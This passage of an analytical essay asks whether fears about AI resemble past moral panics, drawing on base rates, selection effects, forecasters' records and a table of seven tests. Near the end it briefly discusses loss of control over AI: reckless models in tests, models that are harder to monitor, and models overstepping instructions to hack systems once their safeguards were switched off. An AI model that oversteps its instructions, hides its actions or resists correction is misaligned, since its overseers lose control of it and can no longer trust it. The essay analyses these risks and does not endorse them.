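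Appeals to human bias have the same problem. People may exaggerate dangers, but they also ignore dangers that are unpleasant to think about or expensive to prevent. The 2026 essay *On AI Doom* gives the example of pandemics. Specialists had warned of one for decades, yet in 2019 the United States had only 12 million usable N95 masks in stock, while a respiratory outbreak was estimated to require 3.5 billion.

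In Alexander's last reading, coffee is one small piece of evidence among many. Suppose somebody argues that Russia will win the war in Ukraine and mentions that Russia has good tanks. If the speaker picked one of a hundred military factors at random and found Russia ahead, the tanks are slight evidence. If the speaker went looking for something Russia does well, they are almost no evidence, because even a losing army does something well. Jeffries did not pick coffee at random from everything people have feared, so the coffee example is closer to the second case.

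Alexander concedes that he once liked an argument of the same form from his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Russell's story suggests that people who call superhuman AI impossible may be wrong too. But experts were right to call perpetual motion impossible. Rutherford's mistake is no better evidence that superhuman AI is possible than the past panic over coffee is that AI is safe.

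A writer could easily swap in a different example. *AI #45* quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias pointing out that someone could have written the same thread to mock people who worried about crack cocaine in the 1980s. Another reply brought up Radithor, a drink containing radium.

Even the fear of coffee houses may have had some basis. Charles II of England tried to ban them in 1675 because his opponents talked politics there, and he was right that they helped his critics to organise. Thirteen years later his brother James II lost the throne to a Dutch invasion that English nobles had invited, though coffee houses may have had little to do with that.

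LeCun has since used a different argument. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 he called predictions of mass job losses "extremely destructive" and advised people not to listen to chief executives, who have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. This argument is about the speakers' motives, so its strength does not depend on past panics.

### Looking for alarms that failed

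A list of fifty past panics is little better as evidence than a single story if the compiler kept only the false alarms. Suppose two countries have each had 1,000 alarms, of which 900 were false in one country and only 100 were false in the other. A writer could find fifty false alarms in either country, and a reader could not tell from the list which country it came from. This distortion is called a *selection effect*, and it arises when someone chooses cases in a way that depends on their outcome.

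Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay, published by his investment firm a16z, asserts that every new technology that matters "has sparked a moral panic" and supports this by referring readers to Pessimists Archive, a project that collects such panics. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies had the opposite bias to the archive's, because all its cases were real dangers.

People also remember past alarms selectively, because once an alarm proves right, they stop thinking of it as one. They now treat Alice Hamilton's warning about leaded petrol as part of the history of public health and rarely list it with false alarms such as "bicycle face", a condition that cycling was said to cause.

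Andreessen's claim that every important technology sets off a panic also creates a problem for his argument. If harmful and harmless technologies both set off panics, then a panic about AI is no evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. We would need to know how often important technologies do serious harm, and we can't learn that from a list of panics.

Nobody seems to have compiled an unbiased record of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe. A contributor to an online forum for effective altruists, marcel2, asked several people who work on AI safety for a dataset of them and found none. The contributor suggested paying a researcher up to $20,000 to make one that also noted who gave each warning and whether it could have stood up to scrutiny at the time. The count of 88 supposed false alarms is the closest substitute, but it started from cases that critics had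 already chosen.

### Media, machines, poisons or weapons

Even a complete record would not settle which cases to compare AI with. Every new thing belongs to many classes, each with its own base rate, and no statistical rule determines which one to use. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*.

If AI resembles novels, radio and video games, we should expect small average effects and a few real dangers to a minority of users. If it resembles power looms and telephone exchanges, total employment will probably recover, but many of the people it replaces never will. If it resembles leaded petrol and asbestos, the early warnings are right and governments will take decades to act on them.

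Weapons are different again, because a weapon does harm when it works as intended. The history of moral panics has no bearing on whether to restrict nerve gas. The world has avoided nuclear war since 1945, but partly because of treaties, deterrence and luck.

AI is a medium, a machine and a system that can act, so it makes sense to choose past cases separately for each fear about it. But the more closely those cases have to match the fear, the fewer there are, and one or two cases are too few to give a useful base rate.

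Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to put numbers on the problem. The paper compares the arrival of superhuman AI with several kinds of event and estimates from each how likely human extinction would be. These are some of the averages:

| What superhuman AI is compared with | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.005% |
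| Accidents involving AI systems so far | 0.07% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| The arrival of a much more intelligent species, judged by how many other species died out | 6.7% |

The estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes. The estimates also depend on the outcome. For the share of humanity's resources that AI would end up controlling, the averages were between 16% and 26%.

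Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough. Critics of the approach call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a new comparison. Freitas-Groff answers that readers can at least see which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. The high estimates depend heavily on what happened to other animals when humans arrived, so someone who thinks AI is nothing like a new species has a reason to reject them, though this doesn't resolve the disagreement.

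Some people compare fears about AI to a class of past fears that is far too broad. At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that everything "from trains to electricity" had once seemed like the end of the world. Some Victorian doctors thought the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, but that is a much smaller fear than human extinction.

*On AI Doom* counts only fears of human extinction that scientists took seriously for a long time. That excludes gene splicing and the Year 2000 bug, which few experts expected to kill everyone, and particle colliders, which physicists soon decided were safe. It also excludes climate change, which most experts expect to cause serious harm but not extinction, so only nuclear weapons are left. The essay is right that they are a poor reason for complacency, but it is hard to predict how AI will turn out from one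 case, especially when nuclear weapons could still cause a catastrophe.

A response published by the AI news site Transformer argues that a familiar anxiety can return over a technology whose effects are quite different. Its example is that Plato was wrong about writing while the critics of social media were "essentially correct". Experiments have only partly supported those critics, but were a much better guide to the effects of social media than the old complaints about writing.

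### Warnings that no survivor could confirm

A list of past panics also cannot include a warning of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to write the list. Every extinction warning on it will therefore be one that has not come true, however large the risks were.

If people on each of 1,000 planets invented ten dangerous technologies, and each technology carried a 1% risk of extinction, people on about 904 planets would survive all ten. If each risk were 20%, people on only about 107 planets would survive. In both cases, historians on every planet with survivors could truthfully write that predictions of extinction had always been wrong.

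This does not mean that our own past risks were high, and our survival may even be evidence that they were low. If there were 1,000 planets of each kind, nearly nine in ten survivors would be the safer kind. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning still works when there is only one planet and nobody knows how risky it is.

The difficulty also applies only to extinction. People survive famines, wars and reactor accidents, so when a prediction of mass famine fails, the failure is evidence about the people who made it. Scientists can sometimes avoid the difficulty even for extinction. Physicists argued that colliders were safe because neutron stars had survived, and this evidence did not depend on human survival, since people on Earth could have noticed if such stars were missing. marcel2 considers the point about survivors less important than the other weaknesses in the argument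 from past panics, which seems right because very few of the usual examples threatened everyone.

Freitas-Groff's estimate from earlier inventions shows how little we can conclude from a record of zero extinctions. With no extinctions to count, the calculation has to start from an assumption, here equivalent to adding half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After *n* inventions without an extinction, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5 divided by *n* + 1. Seven past cases give about 6%, and eighty-one give about 0.6%. Freitas-Groff's own results run from 0.61% to 6.33%, and the difference comes entirely from whether one counts single inventions or broad categories of them.

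Another argument for calm doesn't depend on a list of panics. The essayist Freddie deBoer finds it suspicious that people so often expect the decisive moment in history to fall within their own lifetimes. Alexander's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* uses a figure of 7%, roughly the share of all people ever born who are alive now, so the coincidence would be less remarkable than it sounds. Alexander adds that 7% measures how surprised we should be if the end came in our lifetimes, not the chance that it will, and admits to not knowing how to calculate that chance.

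### How evidence changes a base rate

The share of past alarms that proved right is only a starting point for judging the alarm about AI. Suppose that 10% of alarms prove right, and that the alarm about AI has a feature found in 30% of right alarms and 5% of wrong ones. That feature would raise the chance that the alarm is right from 10% to 40%. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

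Out of 1,000 alarms, 100 are right, and 30 of those have the feature. The other 900 are wrong, and 45 of those have it. So 75 alarms have the feature, and 30 of them are right. Learning that an alarm has this feature raises the probability that it is right from 10% to 40%.

The strength of such evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often the feature appears in right alarms than in wrong ones. Here it is 30% divided by 5%, or 6. A quicker way to do the calculation is to multiply the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 6, which gives odds of 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%.

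The base rate still matters. If only 2% of alarms proved right, the same feature would raise the probability to about 11%. One also cannot simply multiply the odds by six again for each further feature, because some features tend to occur together. For example, if ten experts have all read the same paper, their opinions are not independent of one another.

The example also shows the argument from past panics at its best. Of the 925 alarms without the feature, 70 are right, so the probability that one of them is right falls from 10% to about 7.6%. Someone who knows only that people are frightened of a new technology can reasonably suspect exaggeration, and can suspect it a little more if nobody offers better evidence. But the reduction is modest, and it should shrink or disappear once there is evidence about the technology itself.

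*On AI Doom* considers a stronger version of the argument. If every generation had expected the end of the world and made a well-reasoned case for it, we should largely ignore our own generation's fears, even if they sounded reasonable. The essay cites the historian Thomas Macaulay, who said that earlier prophets of decline had spoken with "just as much apparent reason" as those of his own time. The argument depends heavily on past fears having been as well reasoned as present ones. Checking this requires comparing people's reasons for fearing bicycles with their reasons for fearing AI, and lists of old headlines usually leave those reasons out.

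### Critics who were right about the change

*The Doomers Were Right*, an essay from October 2025, questions whether the usual examples were failed predictions. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people worse at reciting long poems from memory. Divorce became more common after it became easier, as opponents of the change had warned. According to the essay, many old critics correctly predicted what would change, and we count them as wrong because we no longer mind the change.

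The essay describes most of these changes as worthwhile and does not claim that the critics were right about everything. But it points out that the changes helped to form the values of the people who judge them worthwhile. Its claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works is less convincing, because it offers no evidence.

Readers objected that the essay picks its cases as selectively as any list of panics. People also warned, wrongly, that the game *Dungeons & Dragons* would lead children to Satanism and that the Rapture would come in September 2025. The sceptics claim that people tend to overestimate new dangers, and refuting that would take an unbiased sample of predictions rather than a handful of correct ones. The objection is sound, but a few counterexamples are enough to refute the *Washington Times* column that claimed every innovation had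 improved life for everyone.

Another weakness is that a critic can predict a change correctly but mistake its cause. Divorce laws, for instance, may have loosened partly because attitudes to marriage had already shifted.

The essay's main lesson for AI is that "it turned out fine" combines a fact with a value judgement. Suppose that in 2060 most people have an artificial companion and see nothing wrong with it. Today's critics would have been right about what would happen. It would be harder to say whether they were right to dread it, because the companions would have helped to shape the tastes of the people judging. Those people's approval would still count for something, just as daughters who chose their own husbands had a better claim to judge the result than their fathers did.

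However, people do not get used to everything, and generations who grew up with nuclear weapons still fear them. If the worst fears about AI came true and humanity died out, there would be no later generation to change its mind.

### Judging forecasters by their record

One can check how well the people now giving warnings have predicted AI so far, instead of counting past panics. The historian Rutger Bregman, in *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), describes changing sides after doing this. He used to trust critics such as Ed Zitron, who in 2024 called generative AI a dead-end technology that had peaked. The engineer Dan Luu later went through 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one were wrong.

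Bregman contrasts Zitron with Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 worked at a small nonprofit outside the AI industry. Kokotajlo predicted that by 2026 AI agents would be browsing the web and doing tasks by themselves, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Both predictions came true. He is also the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Bregman reports that the world is now about five months ahead of it. As evidence of the pace, Bregman cites an investigation that the evaluator METR published in November. The investigation found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

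This is much better evidence than the coffee example, because it concerns the same technology and the same people. But Bregman compares one of the worst sceptical forecasters with one of the best alarmed ones, so his comparison also has a selection effect. A fair test would include everyone who made dated predictions. One critic who listed several of Eliezer Yudkowsky's failed early forecasts acknowledged that the list was cherry-picked and that other examples might have made Yudkowsky look better.

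The record also covers only some of what these forecasters predict. Kokotajlo has been right about what AI would be able to do and how many people would use it. *AI 2027* also describes an AI that releases biological weapons in 2030 and kills most of humanity, and nobody has a record of forecasting events like that. His successes are a good reason to take his views on the pace of progress seriously, but a weaker reason to believe that ending. Similarly, Zitron's mistakes about progress don't show that AI is dangerous, though they do undermine the argument of anyone whose only reason for calm was that AI would never amount to much.

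Others think the alarmed side has the bad record. At the conference where Guo spoke, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. In Aesop's fable, the villagers had good reason to trust the boy less after each false alarm, but the false alarms did not make a wolf less likely to come, and eventually one did.

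The accusation holds only if somebody predicted a disaster that was due by now. The 2023 letter calling for a pause gave no date for one, and neither did Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI would become smarter than people within five to twenty years, so that forecast cannot fail before 2043. One writer on AI safety asked on Twitter for specific predictions of catastrophe that had already failed, and nobody supplied one that qualified, although most people who saw the request were probably sympathetic to her side.

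Some advocates set their thresholds for danger too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict rules for models trained with at least 10²³ calculations, arguing that such models could threaten humanity's existence if badly misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that level, and no catastrophe followed. Calling for precautions doesn't mean predicting disaster, and the absence of a disaster doesn't refute someone who gave it a 10% chance. But someone who had given a 10% chance of disaster for each of thirty models would now look badly wrong, because the chance of getting through all thirty safely would have been only about 4%.

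Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects superhuman AI to arrive. He may be right that nobody can know. Because he gives no date, he cannot be shown to be wrong about timing, but he also cannot earn the kind of record on timing that Bregman credits to Kokotajlo.

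## The features that separate justified alarms from panics

Calling an alarm a panic means saying that people fear a danger more than it deserves, which nobody can know without knowing how big the danger is. With a new technology, people usually disagree about exactly that. Picardo (2026), in *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic*, applies Cohen's model to the fear of AI in schools, then concedes that "we don't yet know the true size of the harm". People can still examine an alarm before they know the outcome. Of the seven tests below, the two most useful are whether the harm grows with exposure and whether the evidence holds up under better research. None of the four main worries about AI clearly passes either test yet.

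### The dispute over disproportion

Waddington's article *Mugging as a Moral Panic* (1995, first published in 1986) attacked the best-known use of the idea after Cohen's own. In *Policing the Crisis* (1978), Stuart Hall and colleagues had argued that British alarm over street robbery in the early 1970s was a moral panic, partly because official figures showed that crime was not getting dramatically worse. Waddington replied that they had confused the rate of increase with the size of the increase. If a city has 100 robberies one year, 150 the next and 210 the year after, growth slows from 50% to 40%, but the annual increase rises from 50 robberies to 60.

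Waddington's more lasting complaint was that Hall and colleagues offered no way to tell a panic from a sober assessment. He wrote that without clear criteria of proportion, the term is "no more than a value judgment" (quoted in Hamilton, 2005, *Moral panic revisited*). Someone who uses it is only saying that they think the problem is not serious enough to justify the concern.

Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda answered with four signs of disproportion, which Hamilton lists: people exaggerate the figures, they make figures up, they worry much more about one danger than about another that does as much harm, or their concern rises sharply while the danger stays the same.

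Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, compares the fear of LSD in the 1960s with attitudes to alcohol. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey commission on narcotics called LSD the greatest threat facing the country and more dangerous than the Vietnam War. Alcohol can also cause delusions, and drinking in pregnancy can permanently damage a child, but alcohol provoked far less outrage. Goode adds that some critics contradict themselves by claiming that nobody can measure concern against danger and then insisting that the concern about LSD matched the danger.

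Comparisons like this show that people were inconsistent, but not which attitude was mistaken. Americans may have feared LSD too much, alcohol too little, or both.

Cohen replied to his critics in a new introduction to the 2002 edition of *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). He granted that any measure of proportion is partly a social judgement, and that the sociologists who chose which panics to expose were mostly left-leaning. But he thought very simple methods could settle many factual claims. For example, if about 200 people a year make false claims for asylum, a newspaper that describes the country as flooded with bogus asylum seekers is exaggerating. What an event means to people is harder to measure, and counting the deckchairs the Mods broke could not show how shocked the residents of Brighton should have been.

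Cohen also denied that calling something a panic means it never happened. He wanted sociologists to expose public indifference as well as overreaction, and even hoped to encourage something like a moral panic about massacres and torture in distant countries.

Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, separates factual questions from moral ones more firmly. A sociologist can measure how often something happens, how much damage it does and sometimes how big a risk it poses. But when people disagree about how *wrong* something is, anyone who calls the reaction a panic is taking a side. The label is also unfair if it obscures the original problem. The fear of satanic child abuse that spread in Britain in the early 1990s seems to have had no basis, but ordinary child abuse was real and would have led to new controls even without hysteria.

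Even specialists find it hard to apply the label "moral panic" at the time. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to debunk the fear of child pornography on the internet, but found far more of it than he expected and tried to raise the alarm instead. Six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a journalist asked Jenkins, Goode and another expert whether the American reaction was a moral panic. All three declined to call it one, although it seemed to fit most of the definition. Garland suspects that the term felt indecent after so many deaths, but within six years other writers were applying it to the reaction.

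Garland separates moral panics, which concern threats to a group's moral code, from reactions to material hazards such as nuclear accidents. By this distinction, fear that AI agents will escape control is not a *moral* panic even if it is exaggerated, but disgust at people with AI girlfriends might be. Garland also points out that sociologists have terms for overreaction and denial but none for a reaction that is about right.

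### Seven tests

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University made the most systematic search for early signs of a true alarm. He examined 31 public warnings about the health risks of technologies, including fluoridation, DDT and birth control pills, and used 30 to 50 years of hindsight to decide which were right. An earlier researcher had chosen the cases because they were controversial between 1948 and 1971, so they are a fairer sample than a list of panics. According to the review in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of the 31 warnings were valid.

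Mazur found that heavily publicised warnings were as likely to be valid as others. This counts against some of the clues Goode suggests for spotting a panic, including words like "epidemic" and "unprecedented". Newspapers wrote about "looney gas" in 1924, and leaded petrol was indeed poisonous. The following tests therefore concern a warning's content and source, not how much publicity it received.

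A good warning describes the **causal mechanism** behind the harm, because others can then check each step. After two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger near Liverpool in 1993, the judge suggested that violent videos might be part of the explanation. Newspapers blamed *Child's Play 3*, which one boy's father had supposedly rented. Cohen recounts that the police later checked both homes and the rental records, and found that nobody had watched it or anything like it. But a detailed mechanism is easy to invent. Eric Drexler described one for grey goo, and Craig Anderson described one by which violent games would make players aggressive.

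**Harm that rises with exposure.** If something is harmful, people who get more of it should usually suffer more. The men who made tetraethyl lead at Bayway had far more contact with it than anyone else, and several of them died. But this test can raise false alarms and can also miss real harm. Mary Preston found that children who consumed more crime drama slept worse, but anxious children may have sought it out. And if Jonathan Haidt is right that social media harm whole groups of friends, comparing heavy and light users will miss much of the harm.

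**Predictions that can fail.** People can repeat a warning forever if no event would count against it. *The Triple Revolution* made a testable prediction, and falling unemployment soon counted against it. This test can mislead when harm is slow and hidden. Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop too gradually for the public to notice, so years of apparently good health were no evidence against his warning.

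**Informed people with something to lose** by speaking out have less reason to exaggerate. Mazur found that warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. That supports the part of the test about knowledge, but Mazur did not sort his cases by whether anyone had something to lose. There are also exceptions to his finding. Rachel Carson, who made DDT a public issue, was not working as a research scientist, and Hansen and Tickner trace the false alarm about the MMR vaccine to a 1998 study of 12 children in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal.

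**Blame that falls on a product or practice.** People may blame a group they already dislike, whatever the evidence. Cohen thinks a successful panic needs a "soft target" with little power. This is one reason he gives for why the police never became folk devils after an official inquiry found institutional racism in their investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager in London. But a danger can be real even when prejudice affects whom people blame for it. Many people treated AIDS as a moral failing of gay men, although it was a real and deadly epidemic.

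**Harm that people could not reverse.** Whether a harm can be reversed helps in deciding how long to wait for evidence, but not in deciding whether the warning is true. The intelligence a child loses to lead can't be recovered, whereas a parent can turn off a radio serial. Some chemicals also last so long that exposure continues after a ban, and the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes how they build up in the fat of animals and people. Used alone, this test would forbid far too much. It would have ruled out particle colliders over the fear that one might destroy the Earth, which would have been irreversible but was not a real danger.

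**A real effect should persist as research methods improve**, while an effect produced by poor methods should shrink. In 1967 *Science* published a study that seemed to show LSD damaged chromosomes, and the news spread across the United States. Goode notes that a careful refutation four years later attracted much less attention. But the better study has to be able to detect the harm. The committee appointed after the 1925 conference had better data on leaded petrol than anyone before it, but it missed the danger because its study was too short.

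### Scoring the cases

The table applies these tests to each main fear. Machines appear twice because people made two different predictions about them. The first four fears turned out mostly wrong and the next three mostly right. The last four are about AI. A dagger (†) marks a score based on research done long after the dispute.

| Fear | Clear mechanism | Rises with exposure | Could be proved wrong | Informed source, nothing to gain | Blames product or practice | Hard to reverse | Survives better research |
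|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels corrupt readers | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly† |
| Radio drama harms children | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Untested |
| Video games cause violence | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Machines cause lasting mass unemployment | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No† |
| Machines ruin the workers they replace | Yes | Yes† | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes† |
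| Radio propaganda stirs up hatred | Yes | Yes† | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly† |
| Leaded petrol poisons the public | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes† |
| Chatbots harm vulnerable users | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too early |
| AI changes political opinions | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| AI takes jobs | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
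| People lose control of AI | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too early |

Several of these scores are debatable. Novels score "partly" on surviving better research because studies support only a narrow version of one fear, that some portrayals of suicide lead to imitation. They also score "partly" on blame because many critics seemed to object as much to who was reading, such as servants and tradesmen's daughters, as to what they read. Radio drama scores "partly" on mechanism because experts used the same psychoanalytic ideas to argue both that thrillers upset children and that thrillers calmed them.

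Video games get a "no" in the last column because the estimated effect on aggression has shrunk a lot, and there was never much evidence of an effect on violent crime. Anderson's supporters would say "partly", since the reviews still find a small effect on aggression. The source of the alarm scores "partly" because the psychologists who raised it knew their field but gave up nothing by publishing.

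The mechanism proposed for lasting mass unemployment was incomplete because it ignored the new demand and kinds of work that followed when goods became cheaper. The Luddites knew their trades better than anyone in Parliament, but they score only "partly" as a source because they were defending their own wages. The fear of radio propaganda scores "partly" for holding up under better research because Danning's criticisms weakened the estimate for Rwanda. Commentators such as Dorothy Thompson warned about demagogues on the radio without saying what would prove them wrong.

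Leaded petrol has the strongest row, but its "yes" for exposure was disputable in 1925. The deaths at Bayway showed the effects of large doses, and Robert Kehoe could fairly object that they did not show the effects of traces in the street. "Partly" is the right score for whether Henderson could be proved wrong, because his figure for the lead in New York's air could be checked at once but his prediction of gradual poisoning could not.

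The fear that AI harms vulnerable users gets a "yes" for its source because the psychiatrist who first suggested that chatbots might feed delusions had no product to sell, and OpenAI later published figures that reflected badly on the company. Luccioni and LaCroix cite research suggesting that people's first fears about AI companions are often exaggerated. Heavier users do tend to be lonelier, but they chose how much to use the chatbot, so exposure scores "partly". The possibility of being proved wrong also scores "partly", since nobody has said how few deaths or delusions would show that the fear was overblown.

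One open conversation persuaded people far more than eight weeks of covert argument did, so more exposure does not necessarily mean more effect. Better research has confirmed the immediate persuasive effect but found that most of it wears off. The UK AI Security Institute has expertise, but it exists to study AI risk, so the source scores "partly".

The scores for AI and jobs depend heavily on the Stanford payroll study, but interest rates may explain part of the gap it found for young workers. The worry scores well on predictions because employment figures can contradict Dario Amodei's warning that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear. It gets only a "partly" for its source because Amodei sells AI, though independent economists also study the question.

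Loss of control is the most contested row. Its mechanism scores "partly" because nobody has observed the later steps that would lead to a catastrophe. Exposure scores "no" because there is no series of cases in which more capable systems did more damage. In Anthropic's tests, two newer models were less reckless than Mythos 5. A reader who gives more weight to the evidence that newer models are harder to monitor might score exposure "partly" instead.

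The alarm about AI gets a "yes" for its source because of people like Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up jobs or risked money, not because of chief executives. Amodei has made a prediction with a timeframe in months, but Eliezer Yudkowsky declines to give dates for his.

In all four AI worries, the blame falls mainly on a technology and the companies behind it, but some of the reaction to AI targets people. Luccioni and LaCroix describe "witch hunts" against writers suspected of using AI, which have fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors. Early software for detecting AI-written text was also biased against people writing in a second language. This smaller alarm over suspected AI writing resembles Cohen's panics much more closely than the fear of escaped agents does.

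### Which tests tell the historical cases apart

All three of the historical fears that proved right are supported by evidence that harm rose with exposure, and none of the other four is. No other feature separates the seven cases as well. But economists measured the effects of propaganda and automatic telephone exchanges many decades afterwards, so only the critics of leaded petrol could have used this evidence when it mattered. Whether a fear survives better research separates the cases nearly as well, but takes even longer to establish.

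A clear mechanism helps a little to separate justified alarms from panics, with video games as the exception. Two of the tests hardly help. The first is whether a fear can be refuted. The fears about games and mass unemployment could be, and turned out wrong, while the vaguer warnings about propaganda turned out right. The second is whether a fear blames a product or practice. Nearly all seven do, as expected when the fear is about a technology, so this test is probably more useful for fears about immigrants or youth gangs.

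Irreversible harm also seems to separate the cases neatly, but only because of which cases are in the table. The pattern would disappear if the table included particle colliders or Edward Teller's worry about igniting the atmosphere. It would therefore be a mistake to count the "yes" scores in a row and treat the total as a probability, because the total would mix evidence about whether a warning is true with irreversibility, which is a reason for caution in case it is.

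The table only weakly supports preferring informed sources, because leaded petrol is the only historical case with a "yes". In Mazur's 31 cases, which give stronger support, warnings that reached the press from scientists doing conventional research were right more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen campaigners. Warnings in Mazur's cases were also more likely to be right when they appeared in isolation than when the news was already full of other threats, so any single warning about AI in the autumn of 2026 deserves a little extra doubt. But this is only a rough guide, because Carson's book also appeared soon after other scares, a false one about cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

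### Objections to the tests

The most obvious objection is that anyone who already knows how the cases ended can find tests to fit them. Mazur's method has the same weakness, since he looked for patterns in cases whose outcomes he knew. Hansen and Tickner compared their four confirmed false alarms and found few parallels in when or why people had come to believe in the danger. They concluded that each risk is unique, which casts doubt on any general checklist.

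Two cases left out of the table allow a rough trial of these tests. In 1977 the critics of saccharin had measurable harm in rats, a claim that further research could refute, a product to blame and a disease that can kill, but they were wrong about the risk to people. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had a mechanism and the right expertise but no measured loss of ozone, and they were right. The test that works best in the table, measurable harm, would have given the wrong answer in both cases, though requiring evidence from humans would have corrected the one for saccharin. The tests can make a warning more or less credible, but they can't establish whether it is right. A fairer trial would be to score today's alarms now and check the scores in twenty years.

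Another objection is that new dangers lack data. Measuring harm at different levels of exposure takes time, and so does repeating the research with better methods, so old dangers pass these tests more easily than new ones. A "no" may mean that researchers looked properly and found nothing, or that there has been nothing to study yet. According to the foreword to the European Environment Agency's volume, "misplaced certainty about the absence of harm" has repeatedly delayed action. But nobody had any data on grey goo either, so missing data are not a sign of danger.

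Hamilton notes that Goode and Ben-Yehuda themselves accept that nobody can determine the objective danger of some threats, though they think it is possible for many and perhaps most. Loss of control over AI looks like one of the exceptions. If it is, neither critics of the public's fear nor those who share it can show whether the fear is in proportion to the danger.

Finally, some warnings about AI concern systems that do not exist yet. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that "AI" covers too many different things. That is a good reason to score these warnings separately from warnings about today's software, but not to ignore them. As Cohen wrote of panics in general, people can scrutinise forecasts as well as claims about the present.

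One way to test a warning is to ask what should happen first if it is right. Molina and Rowland's theory implied that chlorine from CFCs would turn up in the stratosphere, and scientists could look for it long before anyone found a hole in the ozone layer. Similarly, if AI systems are likely to escape control, we should expect them to overstep their instructions in small ways before they do so in large ones. They have already done so in small ways, but in the incidents Anthropic examined, people had told the models to hack something and had switched off the usual safeguards.

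The evidence for the fear of losing control would be stronger if a model hid its actions or resisted correction during ordinary work, when nobody had asked it to attack or escape from anything. The fear will deserve a higher score if this happens repeatedly, and a lower one if far more capable agents do ordinary work for years under close observation without doing so.
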